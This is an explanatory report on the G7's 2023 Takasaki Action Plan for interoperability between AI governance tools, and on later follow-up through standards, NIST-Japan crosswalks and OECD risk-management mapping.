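# The G7's 2023 Takasaki Action Plan for Interoperability between Tools for Trustworthy AI

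## What the Takasaki plan is and why the G7 adopted it

The Takasaki plan is a one-page document on artificial intelligence (AI) that the digital and technology ministers of the Group of Seven (G7) adopted on 30 April 2023 in Takasaki, Japan. Its official title is *G7 Action Plan for promoting global interoperability between tools for trustworthy AI*, and it is Annex 5 to the Takasaki declaration, which the ministers issued the same day. The G7 countries were then writing different kinds of AI rules, some binding and some voluntary. The ministers wanted the standards, risk assessments, audits and certificates around these rules to work together across borders, without making the rules themselves identical, so that a company active in several countries would not have to start again in each.

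The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, it has no charter or secretariat. The presidency rotates each year, and the country holding it sets the agenda. G7 decisions have no legal force, but the German Federal Ministry of Health says in *The Group of Seven* that they have considerable political impact because many other countries and international organisations look to them for guidance.

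Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023, and three of its ministers co-chaired the Takasaki meeting on 29 and 30 April: Kono Taro for digital transformation, Matsumoto Takeaki for internal affairs and communications, and Nishimura Yasutoshi for economy, trade and industry. According to the G7 declaration (2023), they invited India, Indonesia and Ukraine as guests, along with the United Nations, the World Bank Group, the International Telecommunication Union, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and a research institute for Southeast and East Asia. The agenda had six themes: cross-border data flows, digital infrastructure, internet governance, emerging technologies, AI, and digital competition. AI takes up ten of the declaration's 59 paragraphs. *Greetings from Hosting Government*, a set of slides by Nishigata, an official of Japan's communications ministry, describes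 interoperability as the focus of the G7 working group's discussions on AI.

### The vocabulary

The reference point for "trustworthy AI" is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which the G7 texts call the OECD AI Principles. The OECD has 38 mostly wealthy member states, including all seven G7 countries. Its recommendations are not legally binding, but members are expected to do their best to carry them out. Under the five principles, AI should serve inclusive growth and well-being; respect human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; be transparent enough for people to understand and challenge its results; be robust, secure and safe; and have people or organisations accountable for it.

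Principles this general give an engineer or an auditor little to work from, and the "tools" are the instruments that fill the gap. The U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022) includes the OECD's definition of tools as instruments and structured methods, whether technical, procedural or educational, that people can use to make their AI applications trustworthy. Examples would include software that tests a system for bias, a procedure for managing risk, or a training course. The G7 ministers use the term more broadly, so that it can cover a whole law. Their examples in the Takasaki declaration are "regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks, technical standards and assurance techniques", the last being checks such as audits.

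A standards body, or "standards development organization" (SDO) in the G7 texts, writes technical standards, which are agreed specifications, test methods or guidelines. The most important venue for AI standards is a joint committee of two such bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). An AI governance framework is the set of laws, guidelines and procedures, binding or not, that a country or organisation applies to AI.

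Interoperability is the ability of different countries' frameworks and tools to work together, so that people working under one set of rules can understand or reuse work done under another. Neither the plan nor the declaration defines the term, which can cover anything from a shared glossary to a regulator in one country accepting a certificate from another.

### From Takamatsu to Takasaki

Japan first raised AI rules at the G7 exactly seven years earlier, at a ministers' meeting in Takamatsu on 29 and 30 April 2016. Sanae Takaichi, then its communications minister, presented eight principles for AI development, including human control of AI networks and respect for human dignity and privacy. The Japan Times (2016) reported that her call for further discussion had general support. Tsuchiya (2018) made a stronger claim in *Towards AI Network Society*, a presentation from the same ministry,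 which states that the participating countries agreed to lead international discussions towards "non-regulatory and non-binding" guidelines. Takaichi also wanted the G7 to work with the OECD on such principles (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *G7 ICT Ministers’ Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference*, 2016). The preference for soft instruments and the reliance on the OECD therefore date back to the G7's first discussion of AI rules.

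In July 2017, an expert group under the ministry finished draft guidelines advising developers to pay attention to whether AI systems could connect and work with one another. The group called this interoperability, but by 2023 the G7 was applying the word to rules.

The OECD adopted its AI principles on 22 May 2019. At Takasaki the ministers wrote that the 2016 discussion had helped to pave the way for them. That was the G7's view under a Japanese chair; the OECD traces its own work on AI to a technology forum it held in 2016. In the principles, the OECD calls on governments to promote "consensus-driven global technical standards for interoperable and trustworthy AI". The G7 countries therefore renewed a four-year-old promise in the Takasaki plan's paragraph on standards. The OECD added an explicit call for interoperable *governance* only in its May 2024 revision.

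The European Union and fourteen countries, including all of the G7, launched the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) on 15 June 2020. It aimed to connect theory and practice through research and practical projects, with experts from industry, universities, governments and civil society. Its founders placed the secretariat at the OECD in Paris.

The plan's closest precursor is the EU-US roadmap of 1 December 2022, which also contains the OECD's definition of tools. In the roadmap, the EU and US acknowledged that they might differ over who should assess risks and how to balance regulation with voluntary measures. They proposed to cooperate anyway on common terms, on international standards and tools, and on monitoring AI risks, with an expert group and a work plan for each area. The roadmap also provided for a shared public collection of metrics and methods, whose contents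 would not constrain either side's regulation. The Takasaki plan does not mention the roadmap, but it covers the same subject and relies on the same idea, that countries can share tools while they disagree about law.

### The split among the G7 in early 2023

In February 2023, with Japan's G7 presidency in view, Hiroki Habuka, a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, examined how far the G7 countries disagreed about regulating AI. His paper, *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation*, sorted them into two groups. The first was moving towards general laws with obligations for at least high-risk AI and significant sanctions for breaches. It consisted of France, Germany and Italy, which the EU's draft AI Act would cover, and Canada, which had proposed an AI and data act in June 2022. Japan and the United Kingdom, in the second group, relied on non-binding guidance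 and sector-specific rules. Japan's economy ministry had concluded in 2021 that binding requirements across all AI systems were "unnecessary at the moment", since detailed rules could not keep up with the technology. Habuka placed the United States in the second group for the time being, but thought it might move towards the first if Congress passed a bill such as the Algorithmic Accountability Act.

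Habuka based the case for cooperation on what the two groups had in common. Both took their goals from the OECD AI Principles or similar ones. Both recommended or required impact assessments, records of how AI systems operate and information for the people affected, at least where the risk was high. Even the countries that wanted binding law had not yet written the detailed requirements, so countries could still shape them together.

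After the summit, Habuka himself pointed out a weakness in this argument in CSIS's *The Path to Trustworthy AI*. Frameworks can use the same terms but different methods. The EU draft and the American risk management framework were both "risk-based", but the EU draft sorted systems into four classes by purpose and user, while the American framework had organisations weigh the size and probability of harm for each system. An assessment under one would not automatically provide the information needed for the other.

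In the February paper Habuka set out three steps, from easy to hard:

- Countries could begin by sharing cases: which AI systems had caused harm, and which technical or organisational measures had worked against it.
- Where good practice proved general enough, standards bodies could turn it into international standards. In countries with binding laws these would clarify what the law required, and elsewhere they would give companies and courts a measure of responsible conduct.
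- Finally, a country could accept a certificate or an impact assessment that a company had obtained or carried out under another country's rules.

Habuka used the term "interoperability" only for the last step. He thought it premature to discuss the specifics because the countries had not yet adopted their AI rules, and recommended the first two steps as preparation.

Industry wanted something similar. On 25 April 2023, four days before the meeting, Tech7 (2023), a group of technology industry associations from the G7 countries, asked the ministers to respect industry-led standardisation, above all in ISO and IEC, and to work for conditions in which companies could comply with regulation without governments mandating particular technologies. It also wanted the G7 to sponsor work in GPAI on shared terms for trustworthy AI and risk management, and it backed cross-border "regulatory sandboxes",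 in which companies try out AI products supervised by regulators from more than one country. For cybersecurity, but not for AI, Tech7 went further and asked for mutual recognition frameworks.

In the declaration, the ministers met the first of these wishes by encouraging standards from "private sector-led multistakeholder processes". The plan does not include sandboxes or shared terminology.

### The document

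In the plan itself, which runs to about 350 words, the G7 ministers cover five points, one to a paragraph:

1. They resolve to support interoperable tools as a way of building trust in AI and keeping conditions open for innovation.
2. They support broad participation in standards bodies and resolve to raise awareness of international AI standards, help people take part in writing them and encourage their adoption.
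3. They undertake to try to hold a workshop or roundtable on interoperability and on tools such as risk assessment, auditing and possible certification schemes.
4. They welcome work on metrics and tools with the OECD, GPAI and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, and intend to cooperate on coming questions about AI, including generative AI.
5. They seek to engage developing and emerging economies so that these adopt the OECD AI Principles, and they welcome efforts at interoperability around the world.

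The plan's Japanese and English titles differ. The heading of the Japanese government's provisional translation, *AI ガバナンスの相互運用性を促進等するためのアクションプラン*, means roughly "action plan for promoting the interoperability of AI governance, and related aims", and doesn't mention tools. *G７デジタル・技術大臣会合の閣僚宣言における「責任あるAIとAIガバナンス」のポイント*, a one-page summary from Japan's Cabinet Office, likewise has an English heading with "AI governance frameworks" where the official title has "tools for trustworthy AI". The Japanese heading fits the body of the plan better, even in English. The first paragraph is about interoperable tools, but each of the other four refers to interoperability between governance frameworks. The plan is more ambitious than the technical project on audits and test methods that someone might expect from the English title alone.

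### How much the ministers promised

The plan's verbs indicate how firmly the ministers committed to each action. "Resolve" is the firmest, but they used it for loosely defined actions: supporting, raising awareness, building capability and encouraging. It would be hard to show that a government had failed to encourage something. With "endeavor", in the third paragraph, the ministers promised only to try to hold a workshop or roundtable, though this is the one event in the plan that an outsider could later check. With "welcome" they approved of collaboration without promising any specific collaboration, and with "seek" they expressed an aim.

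The plan also sets no deadline, provides no funding, makes no one responsible for any of its five points, and requires no progress reports. After the summit, Habuka found it "not entirely clear" what cooperation would follow beyond existing national policies and partnerships with international bodies.

Ministers promised little in the plan partly because the G7 cannot bind its members and has no staff to carry out tasks. They also could hardly set a date for accepting each other's certificates under laws that did not yet exist. But these limits don't fully explain why they promised so little, because the same ministers promised much more on data that day.

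Their subject there was "Data Free Flow with Trust", a 2019 Japanese initiative to let data cross borders while protecting privacy, security and intellectual property. In the declaration, the ministers endorsed a new body for it, the Institutional Arrangement for Partnership. They aimed to launch it "in the coming months", said they would convene meetings about its work, and promised to report to later meetings of G7 leaders and ministers. In Annex 1, the G7 (2023) listed subjects for this body, such as model contract clauses and rules that force companies to store data locally, and described the OECD as well suited to advance the effort. The annex has no budget either, but it was clear who was supposed to do what next, and in December the G7 (2023) ministers followed up with a concept paper on setting up the body.

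The G7 had agreed a roadmap for the data initiative in 2021 and an action plan in 2022, and the Takasaki annex built on both. But the ministers had no earlier G7 plan for interoperability between AI governance frameworks. In that respect, the Takasaki plan was at about the same stage as the data work had been in 2021, when the G7 had a roadmap but no body to carry it out.

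## How standards and assessment tools were to connect different AI rules

The practical part of the Takasaki plan is in its second and third paragraphs. The second covers international standards, and the third covers a meeting of experts on risk assessment, auditing and certification.

### Three promises on standards

The G7 ministers began by supporting "inclusive stakeholder participation" in standards bodies, then made three promises. They did not list the stakeholders, but Japan's Cabinet Office mentioned small firms, start-ups and academia in its summary of the Takasaki declaration.

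The first was to raise awareness of efforts to develop AI standards. That includes drafts, which companies can still influence, as well as finished texts. The second was to build people's capability to take part in the drafting. Committee work takes years, and a large company can spare an engineer for it more easily than a start-up can.

The third promise, to encourage the adoption of international standards, bears most directly on interoperability, but the ministers did not say whether they meant adoption by companies or by governments. A company adopts a standard by following it, while a government can adopt one by referring to it in a law or in the conditions for public contracts. If only companies adopt a standard, the laws they face differ as much as before.

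At G7 level, the follow-up consisted mostly of similar statements. In December 2023 the G7 (2023) ministers endorsed principles under which AI developers and other organisations should develop and, "where appropriate", adopt international technical standards. In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 ministers reaffirmed their support for standards development led by the private sector. Neither passage provides for training or money. Some practical work took place at national level. AISI Japan (2024), the country's AI Safety Institute, listed support for the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI among its tasks, though Japan would probably have supported the committee without the plan.

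The committee's best-known product since then is ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities, risk procedures and reviews through which an organisation controls its use of AI. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets the standard. *AI Governance Day*, a report from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, dates the standard to December 2023 and the committee's guidance on AI risk management, ISO/IEC 23894, to February 2023. The guidance therefore came before the Takasaki meeting, and the standard came out only seven months after it, too soon for the plan to have started the work.

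### The workshop

The workshop or roundtable that the ministers promised to try to hold was meant for experts and innovators from G7 members. In paragraph 3 the ministers listed four topics for it:

- the challenges and opportunities in adopting trustworthy AI systems;
- support for small firms, start-ups and others that operate internationally;
- the opportunities and challenges of developing and deploying trustworthy AI across borders;
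- the benefits of regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks, international standards and certification schemes.

The second topic is the most concrete. A small firm selling in several G7 countries has to learn each country's rules, however few customers it has there. The list omits the hardest question, whether one country would accept an audit from another, although the experts could have raised it under the third or fourth topic.

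It is unclear whether the G7 ever held this workshop. Neither Nishigata's slides nor the Cabinet Office's summary gave a date or a host. On 28 June 2023 officials of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications briefed an expert group on the results of the Takasaki and Hiroshima meetings. The ministry's minutes, *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議（第24回）ＡＩガバナンス検討会（第20回）合同会議 議事概要* (2023), do not mention a workshop. Nor did the ministers mention one in December, when they reviewed the year's work on generative AI and agreed a work plan for the next. They did welcome a separate roundtable of the G7's data protection and privacy authorities.

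Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, follows the plan through to the Hiroshima AI Process and lists no workshop. The event with the closest name, described in GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *GPAI Tokyo Innovation Workshop 2025* (2025), was a GPAI event. The G7 workshop may still have taken place, since experts can meet without a public notice.

The June minutes suggest why the event might have been delayed. Iida, the ministry's special negotiator, told the group that the leaders' first task for them was to develop a common G7 position on generative AI, so discussions had to focus on it. He expected wider AI questions to go back to the OECD because the G7 had too little time for them.

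Part of the workshop's agenda came up again in March 2024, when the ministers endorsed a report, due by the end of that year, on what helps and hinders AI adoption by companies, especially small ones. The report was to involve stakeholders in discussing the obstacles. The ministers presented it as a proposal of the Italian presidency and did not connect it to the Takasaki plan.

### How evidence could cross a border

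ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* compares the current state of AI testing to buying a car from a dealer who answers every question about speed, safety and running costs with assurances instead of figures. Buyers can compare cars only if manufacturers measure the same things in the same way.

Suppose a Japanese company wants to sell recruitment software in France. EU law treats AI for recruitment as high-risk. With a shared standard, the evidence could travel as follows:

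1. A standards body defines the terms, the test method and the records a company must keep. For software that sorts applicants, the standard might fix how to count wrong classifications and how to describe the test data.
2. The company runs the test in Japan by that method and keeps the records.
3. An assessor in France who knows the standard reads the records and can tell what the company tested, on which data, and what the figures mean. The assessor may not need to repeat the test.
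4. The assessor compares the results with what EU law requires, which may be more than Japanese guidance recommends.

Habuka wrote for CSIS in June 2023 that standards give countries with different regulations a common platform for assessing AI systems. One of his examples was an ISO/IEC standard on assessing how well machine learning systems classify things.

A standard helps with the first three steps. In the fourth, the assessor still applies local law, and being readable does not make a test report legally valid. For that, French law would have to accept evidence produced under the standard, and the authorities would have to trust whoever produced it. If the company wanted its Japanese certificate to replace a European one, the EU would normally need an agreement with Japan. Habuka had proposed this as the last of three steps in February 2023, but in the plan the ministers only put "potential"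 certification schemes on a workshop agenda.

In June 2023, Endo, a member of the Japanese expert group, argued that frameworks could not be interoperable without a common yardstick, and asked whether Japan's new AI guidelines would contain one. Takamura, a ministry official, replied that even the most innovation-friendly draft of the EU's AI Act provided for outside bodies to certify high-risk AI, as well as for a register of certificates and a CE mark, the label for products that meet EU rules. He agreed that someone would have to spell out the yardstick, but questioned how far general guidelines could go into such technical detail. He also expected Japan's guidelines to match what the G7 and OECD agreed but differ somewhat from American or European rules.

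### One requirement in two frameworks

The United States and Japan have since compared their voluntary AI frameworks directly, using crosswalks, which are tables that match one framework to another item by item. The American framework is the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a guide for organisations that design, develop or use AI. The Japanese one is the AI Guidelines for Business, which the government published in April 2024. According to AISI Japan (2025), the two sides released a crosswalk of terms on 30 April 2024 and one of concepts on 18 September.

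NIST's *Crosswalk 2*, the comparison of concepts, covers 39 topics. Each row lists the relevant items in the American framework, the sections of the Japanese guidelines that Japan identified as addressing the same topic, and a comment on how they compare. The row for "decommission", or taking an AI system out of service, matches Govern 1.7 and Manage 2.4 in the American framework with two entries in the Japanese guidelines' Appendix 5, which is for businesses that use AI. According to the comment, the American framework stresses mechanisms and responsibilities for retiring a system safely, while the Japanese guidelines focus on what stakeholders need to be told once its use has ended.

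Suppose a Japanese bank has retired a credit-scoring system, and an American partner wants to check the retirement against the NIST framework. The bank can show the notices it sent to customers. The partner can use the crosswalk to find the related NIST items and see that the notices cover only part of the subject. The partner would still have to ask who was responsible for the shutdown and what the bank did to make it safe. Conversely, an American bank's shutdown procedure might not show that anyone had informed the customers.

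The crosswalk also doesn't specify how much evidence is enough under either framework, or whether one document could serve for both. It doesn't require anyone in either country to accept the other's assessment.

This row states a difference, but for 33 of the 39 topics the comment is "No differences noted". NIST explains in a footnote that this means it identified no major conceptual differences, not that there are none. The caution is justified, because in NIST's *Crosswalk 1*, which compares terms, the Japanese column has no definition of privacy, explainability or interpretability and no clear mention of resilience. All four are among the topics with no differences noted. Two governments can both care about privacy and still disagree on what it covers, and an auditor needs a definition to decide whether a system protects it.

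Crosswalks also go out of date. Japan revised its guidelines in March 2025, according to CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains*. In July 2025 the US government called for removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion and to climate change from the NIST framework. The crosswalk's rows on diversity and environmental impact would need rechecking after such a change.

Japan's institute thinks the exercise could also help compare the guidelines of many countries, with the NIST framework as the reference point. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, a list of such tables, includes frameworks from Singapore and South Korea as well as ISO/IEC standards. A company could match the Japanese guidelines to the NIST framework, and then the framework to ISO/IEC 23894, but the second match is much less detailed. The table for that standard (NIST, 2025) matches the whole "Govern" part of the framework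 to a group of clauses on subjects such as leadership, resources and communication. An assessor who relied on both tables would learn little more than where to look in the ISO/IEC text.

The crosswalks are the kind of tool the G7 ministers wanted, but there is little sign that the Takasaki plan produced them. Neither table mentions the plan. A more direct origin is a November 2023 joint statement in which American and Japanese ministers encouraged NIST to work with Japan's Information Technology Promotion Agency. They also emphasised G7 collaboration on AI governance, so the G7 may have helped indirectly. But NIST's list includes countries outside the G7, and the practice seems to be older than the plan. A slide from AISI Japan shows a crosswalk between the NIST framework and the final draft of ISO/IEC 23894, so it was probably made before the standard came out in February 2023.

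### Habuka's objections and his case for different rules

In June 2023 Habuka pointed to two problems that the G7 texts left unsolved. One was that "risk-based" meant different things in the EU and the United States. He thought the two uses might share little more than the general principle that regulation should be necessary and proportionate. If so, the G7's agreement on "risk-based" rules is of almost no help to a company trying to work out which assessment it needs.

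The other was the link between standards and regulation. A business that follows an international standard can still face conflicting demands if the standard does not fit each country's regulations and civil liability rules. Habuka also warned that technical standards alone could not deal with matters such as bias and fairness, which need continuing discussion with the people involved. For example, a standard can specify how to measure the difference between a system's error rates for men and women, but lawmakers and courts still have to decide how large a difference is unlawful.

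Habuka nevertheless supports interoperability, and made a fuller case for it in CSIS's *Japan’s Agile AI Governance in Action* in October 2025. The EU requires providers of high-risk AI to have risk management, technical documentation, transparency and quality management, and Japan's guidelines recommend largely the same things. A company that leaves them out can face enforcement in the EU for the omission itself, whereas in Japan enforcement depends on whether harm has occurred. Habuka attributes such differences partly to views of the relationship between people and machines, and considers neither approach better. On this view, countries can share working methods while keeping their own laws.

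The argument is convincing for paperwork. If the EU and Japan both ask for a risk assessment, a company can try to write one that serves for both, and shared standards would make this easier. The argument is weaker where the EU imposes a duty that Japan does not, such as human oversight of high-risk systems, because there may be no Japanese evidence to reuse. It also doesn't answer Habuka's own 2023 question about how a standard acquires legal effect. Japan has a particular interest in this approach, which *Norms in New Technological Domains* attributes to the country's inability to set standards through market power, as the United States can, or to lead global standardisation, as the EU can.

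### Laws and standards up to late 2026

The division among G7 members has shifted since Habuka described it in 2023. He had counted Canada among the countries moving towards binding law, but its proposed AI and data act lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Of the countries in that group, only the three EU members now have the general law he expected.

Japan moved a little in the other direction and passed an AI law in May 2025, which took full effect on 1 September. The law creates a strategic headquarters under the prime minister and lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and advise companies. But companies need only endeavour to meet their duties under it and face no penalties, and the AI Guidelines for Business remain voluntary. The law also directs the government to write guidelines in line with international norms, so Japan still relies on the kind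 of instrument the Takasaki plan was meant to connect. The United States continued to regulate by sector. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 made technological dominance the goal, and Habuka reads it as an attempt to export American values through standards.

The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, gives standards a legal role. European standards bodies write them at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has approved a standard and the EU's *Official Journal* carries a reference to it, companies can use it to show that they meet the corresponding legal requirements. Habuka found this link between standards and law missing from the G7 texts. The EU uses its own standards for this, and Smith writes in a newsletter that one reason is that the Act contains elements that existing international standards do not cover, some of them in areas with no established practice. So a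 company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate cannot assume that it meets the EU's requirements.

In April 2025, Kroet (2025) reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* that work on the European standards was behind schedule and would probably run into 2026. That October, the two main standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, adopted what they called an exceptional and temporary measure. If a draft did well in public consultation, they could skip the final formal vote and leave the remaining comments for the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025).

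In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, cites delays in producing standards and naming national authorities as part of the background. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council of Ministers have since approved new deadlines of 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk AI systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

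In July 2026 the drafts on risk management, cybersecurity, logging and taxonomy were still out for consultation, and those on bias and data quality had not reached that stage. The standard on quality management was the furthest along and had passed a formal vote. On 19 October the Commission announced that the *Official Journal* carried a reference to it as EN 18286:2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. These standards exist because the EU needed them for its own law, and nothing in their history suggests that the Takasaki plan played a part.

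However, they have run into the participation problem that the ministers raised in paragraph 2. CEN and CENELEC maintained that the consultation stage kept the process open to everyone even without a final vote. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 to make the development of the AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

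## The work given to the OECD and other international bodies

The G7 ministers relied on international organisations as well as standards bodies. In paragraph 4 of the Takasaki plan, they welcomed work with the OECD, GPAI and UNESCO on "metrics and tools" and named the OECD as a place to discuss future questions about AI. In paragraph 5, they said they wanted developing and emerging economies to take up the OECD's principles in order to strengthen democratic values and human rights.

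In a more specific passage of the Takasaki declaration, the G7 ministers commended the OECD's "work to date" on mapping what frameworks for trustworthy AI have in common and where they differ, and said they intended to support it. That work was well under way by March 2022, thirteen months before the meeting, when OECD slides set out plans for a risk assessment framework "to facilitate global interoperability" and included a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI.

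The ministers mostly endorsed what the OECD was already doing and gave the OECD no formal mandate. Its instructions came from its own Council, which had told the organisation's digital policy committee to write practical guidance on the OECD AI Principles and to provide a forum on AI policy. The endorsement may still have helped, since the G7 countries are OECD members and have a say in what it works on.

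UNESCO had a smaller role than the OECD, which the G7 mentioned more often than any other body. The ministers did not assign UNESCO any particular tool or metric. UNESCO had its own *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, and CSIS counted it among the organisations likely to develop tools first. In March 2024 the G7 ministers again listed UNESCO beside the OECD, this time as a source of support for their discussions on subjects such as AI in the public sector.

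### Comparing the risk frameworks

The OECD's main result was a comparison of frameworks for AI risk management, the process by which an organisation works out what harm an AI system could do and what to do about it. An OECD expert group on AI risk and accountability had planned the work in five steps:

1. Match the main frameworks to a common outline.
2. List the differences in their concepts and terms.
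3. Turn the findings into advice on responsible business conduct.
4. Study whether certification schemes fit OECD standards.
5. Build an online tool with which companies could compare frameworks.

For the first step, the group listed frameworks from ISO, NIST, the EU and its standards bodies, the Council of Europe, UNESCO, the OECD and the IEEE, an engineers' association that writes standards. On 18 July 2023, less than three months after the Takasaki meeting, Caira, an OECD policy analyst, presented the main findings in *OECD.AI work promoting interoperability of AI risk management frameworks*. The OECD published the full report, *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management*, in November.

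The common outline came from an earlier OECD report and has four parts, which the OECD's *Steering AI's Future* (2025) summarises:

- **Define** the scope and context of the system, the people and organisations involved, and the criteria for judging risk.
- **Assess** the risks at individual, aggregate and societal levels.
- **Treat** the risks, by stopping, preventing or reducing harm in proportion to the risk.
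- **Govern** the process as a whole.

The frameworks differed in the order of the work, the intended readers, the risks they covered and the words they used. But the OECD found that all of them generally had the same intended outcome, responsible and trustworthy AI, and used processes that were "similar and sometimes functionally equivalent". Two frameworks are functionally equivalent if an organisation following either would do much the same work, even if the steps have different names.

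NIST calls the first part of the outline "Map" in its framework, while the term in ISO 31000, a general standard for managing risk, is "Scope". In a later glossary, the OECD treats the two terms as names for the same broad set of actions, but considers NIST's version the most specific to AI. NIST recommends that an organisation record the system's purpose and uses, the risks in its components, including software and data, and its effects on individuals, groups and society.

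Work done under "Map" is easier to reuse for the equivalent step in ISO 31000 than the other way round. For example, a hospital preparing to use software that flags suspicious X-rays could probably reuse much of its "Map" record for the ISO step. If its staff had followed only ISO 31000, they would have set the boundaries of the exercise but might never have asked which patients' images the developer used to train the software.

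Most of the differences were in the "Govern" part. Monitoring is one source of confusion because it is a separate step in ISO 31000 but part of internal governance in the NIST framework. An auditor who knows this can find the monitoring records under another heading.

Differences in what counts as a risk are harder to deal with. The EU's AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to public interests and fundamental rights. NIST and ISO 31000 also include good consequences. The OECD's guidelines for multinational companies cover harm to people, society and the environment, including harm linked to a company's suppliers and customers. A company could complete all four parts under one definition and leave out a risk that matters under another.

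The comparison can therefore help a company avoid running four separate risk procedures, but it does not establish whether a given risk is acceptable or whether a regulator in another country would accept the company's assessment. It also does not resolve Habuka's objection that "risk-based" means different things in the EU and the United States.

### From comparison to guidance

In 2026, the OECD reached the third of its five steps by publishing the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. Due diligence here means finding, preventing and accounting for harm connected with a company's business, including harm through its suppliers and customers.

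The guidance continues the mapping on a larger scale. The OECD begins each step with a table of related provisions in other frameworks. The table for the first step, on company policies and management, has 18 entries. It matches the step to the whole "Govern" part of the NIST framework, Articles 9 and 17 of the EU's AI Act, and Article 34 of South Korea's AI law. The comparison also covers frameworks from Singapore, Australia and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), so it extends well beyond the G7.

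The OECD warns that the table is "not an equivalency framework", because the other frameworks' expectations may differ in scope and nature. This is more cautious than the 2023 wording, but the two statements are compatible. In 2023 the OECD was comparing the general process, and two frameworks can share a process even if one requires much more at each stage. Article 9 of the AI Act is also binding law, whereas the NIST framework is voluntary. A company can use the table to find the relevant parts of each framework, but not to show that it has complied.

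OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that had lobbied for a stronger text, was disappointed that the guidance did not identify the many human and environmental risks of AI, but still thought it useful. Its criticism concerns a limit of any such mapping, since comparing frameworks will not reveal a risk that none of them covers adequately.

The online comparison tool is harder to trace. In November 2026 the OECD's AI website offered a policy toolkit, an AI incident monitor and an index of countries' progress, but its menu listed no tool for comparing risk frameworks. The tables in the guidance partly serve that purpose.

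### What a listing in the catalogue means

The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* is the closest match to the "metrics and tools" of paragraph 4. It is a public website where developers and others can submit technical, procedural and educational tools. Each entry briefly describes a tool and labels it by the OECD principles it serves, its purpose, its intended users and the stage of an AI system's life at which it is useful. Users can also describe their experience with a tool. The catalogue also includes metrics, often as formulas, for properties such as fairness or robustness.

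The OECD's description of the catalogue does not give the number of entries. The number changes because the OECD adds some tools automatically and its rules provide for removing those that nobody has updated for two years.

A tool's inclusion is not a sign of quality. The OECD says that its staff vet submissions for "accuracy and objectivity", but it also says in a disclaimer on the same page that the tools are "not vetted or endorsed" by the OECD or its members. Most likely, staff check the entry and not the tool, so they can confirm that a program claims to detect bias without testing whether it does.

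For the automatic additions, the OECD searches GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and selects projects by how often other users have copied or bookmarked them. The description gives the cut-off as the top 1% in one place and the top 10% in another. ChatGPT then assigns some of the labels, which the OECD says it reviews. A bias test may be popular because programmers find it convenient and still be the wrong one for a particular hospital or employer.

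The catalogue makes tools easier to find, which helps small companies that do not know what exists, but it contributes less to interoperability. Two companies can choose different fairness metrics from it and get figures that are not comparable, because the formulas measure different things. People still have to agree on which metric to use for which purpose, and the OECD acknowledges in *Steering AI's Future* that agreed metrics may not yet exist for qualities such as explainability and privacy.

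### The 2024 revision and the merger with GPAI

The OECD revised its AI Principles on 3 May 2024. It now recommends that governments work together, at home and across borders, to make their AI rules and policies interoperable "as appropriate", and the heading of that recommendation also includes the word "interoperable". The OECD said it made the change because the number of AI policies around the world was growing.

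This wording is close to that of the Takasaki plan, and the G7 countries took part in the revision as OECD members. But the OECD was already due to review the principles after five years, and it based the changes on that review. The wording is also weak, since each government can decide what is "appropriate".

The OECD's earlier update to its definition of an AI system, on 8 November 2023, may matter more in practice. One purpose was to make clear that the definition covers systems that generate content. According to the glossary in the OECD's due diligence guidance, the EU's AI Act, the NIST framework, the Council of Europe's AI convention and ASEAN's guide all use the OECD definition, refer to it or depart from it only slightly. A company can therefore expect the same product to count as AI in many places, even if the resulting duties differ.

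GPAI and the OECD, two of the three bodies that the ministers named as separate partners in paragraph 4, have since largely merged. At a summit in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July 2024, they announced an integrated partnership under the GPAI name. It had 44 member countries: the OECD's 38, plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. The European Union also takes part. The two organisations began to merge their expert networks, and the OECD's had more than 400 members. The partnership reduces the risk of duplicate work and lets India and Senegal work with the OECD as partners without being OECD members.

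### Developing and emerging economies

Countries can adhere to the OECD AI Principles without joining the OECD, and some did so from the start. According to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first signatories were the OECD's 36 members at the time, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, which includes China and India, also welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD's.

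The number of non-members adhering to the OECD's Recommendation on AI has grown slowly since July 2021. White & Case's *AI Watch*, a law firm's tracker, counts 46 adhering governments at that time. The OECD had 38 members by then, including Colombia and Costa Rica, so eight adherents were non-members. Alriyadh Daily's *Kingdom Joins OECD Recommendation on AI, First International Standard in Field* put the number of non-members at ten when Saudi Arabia adhered, after the Takasaki meeting. That is a net gain of two, and some of it may have come before the plan.

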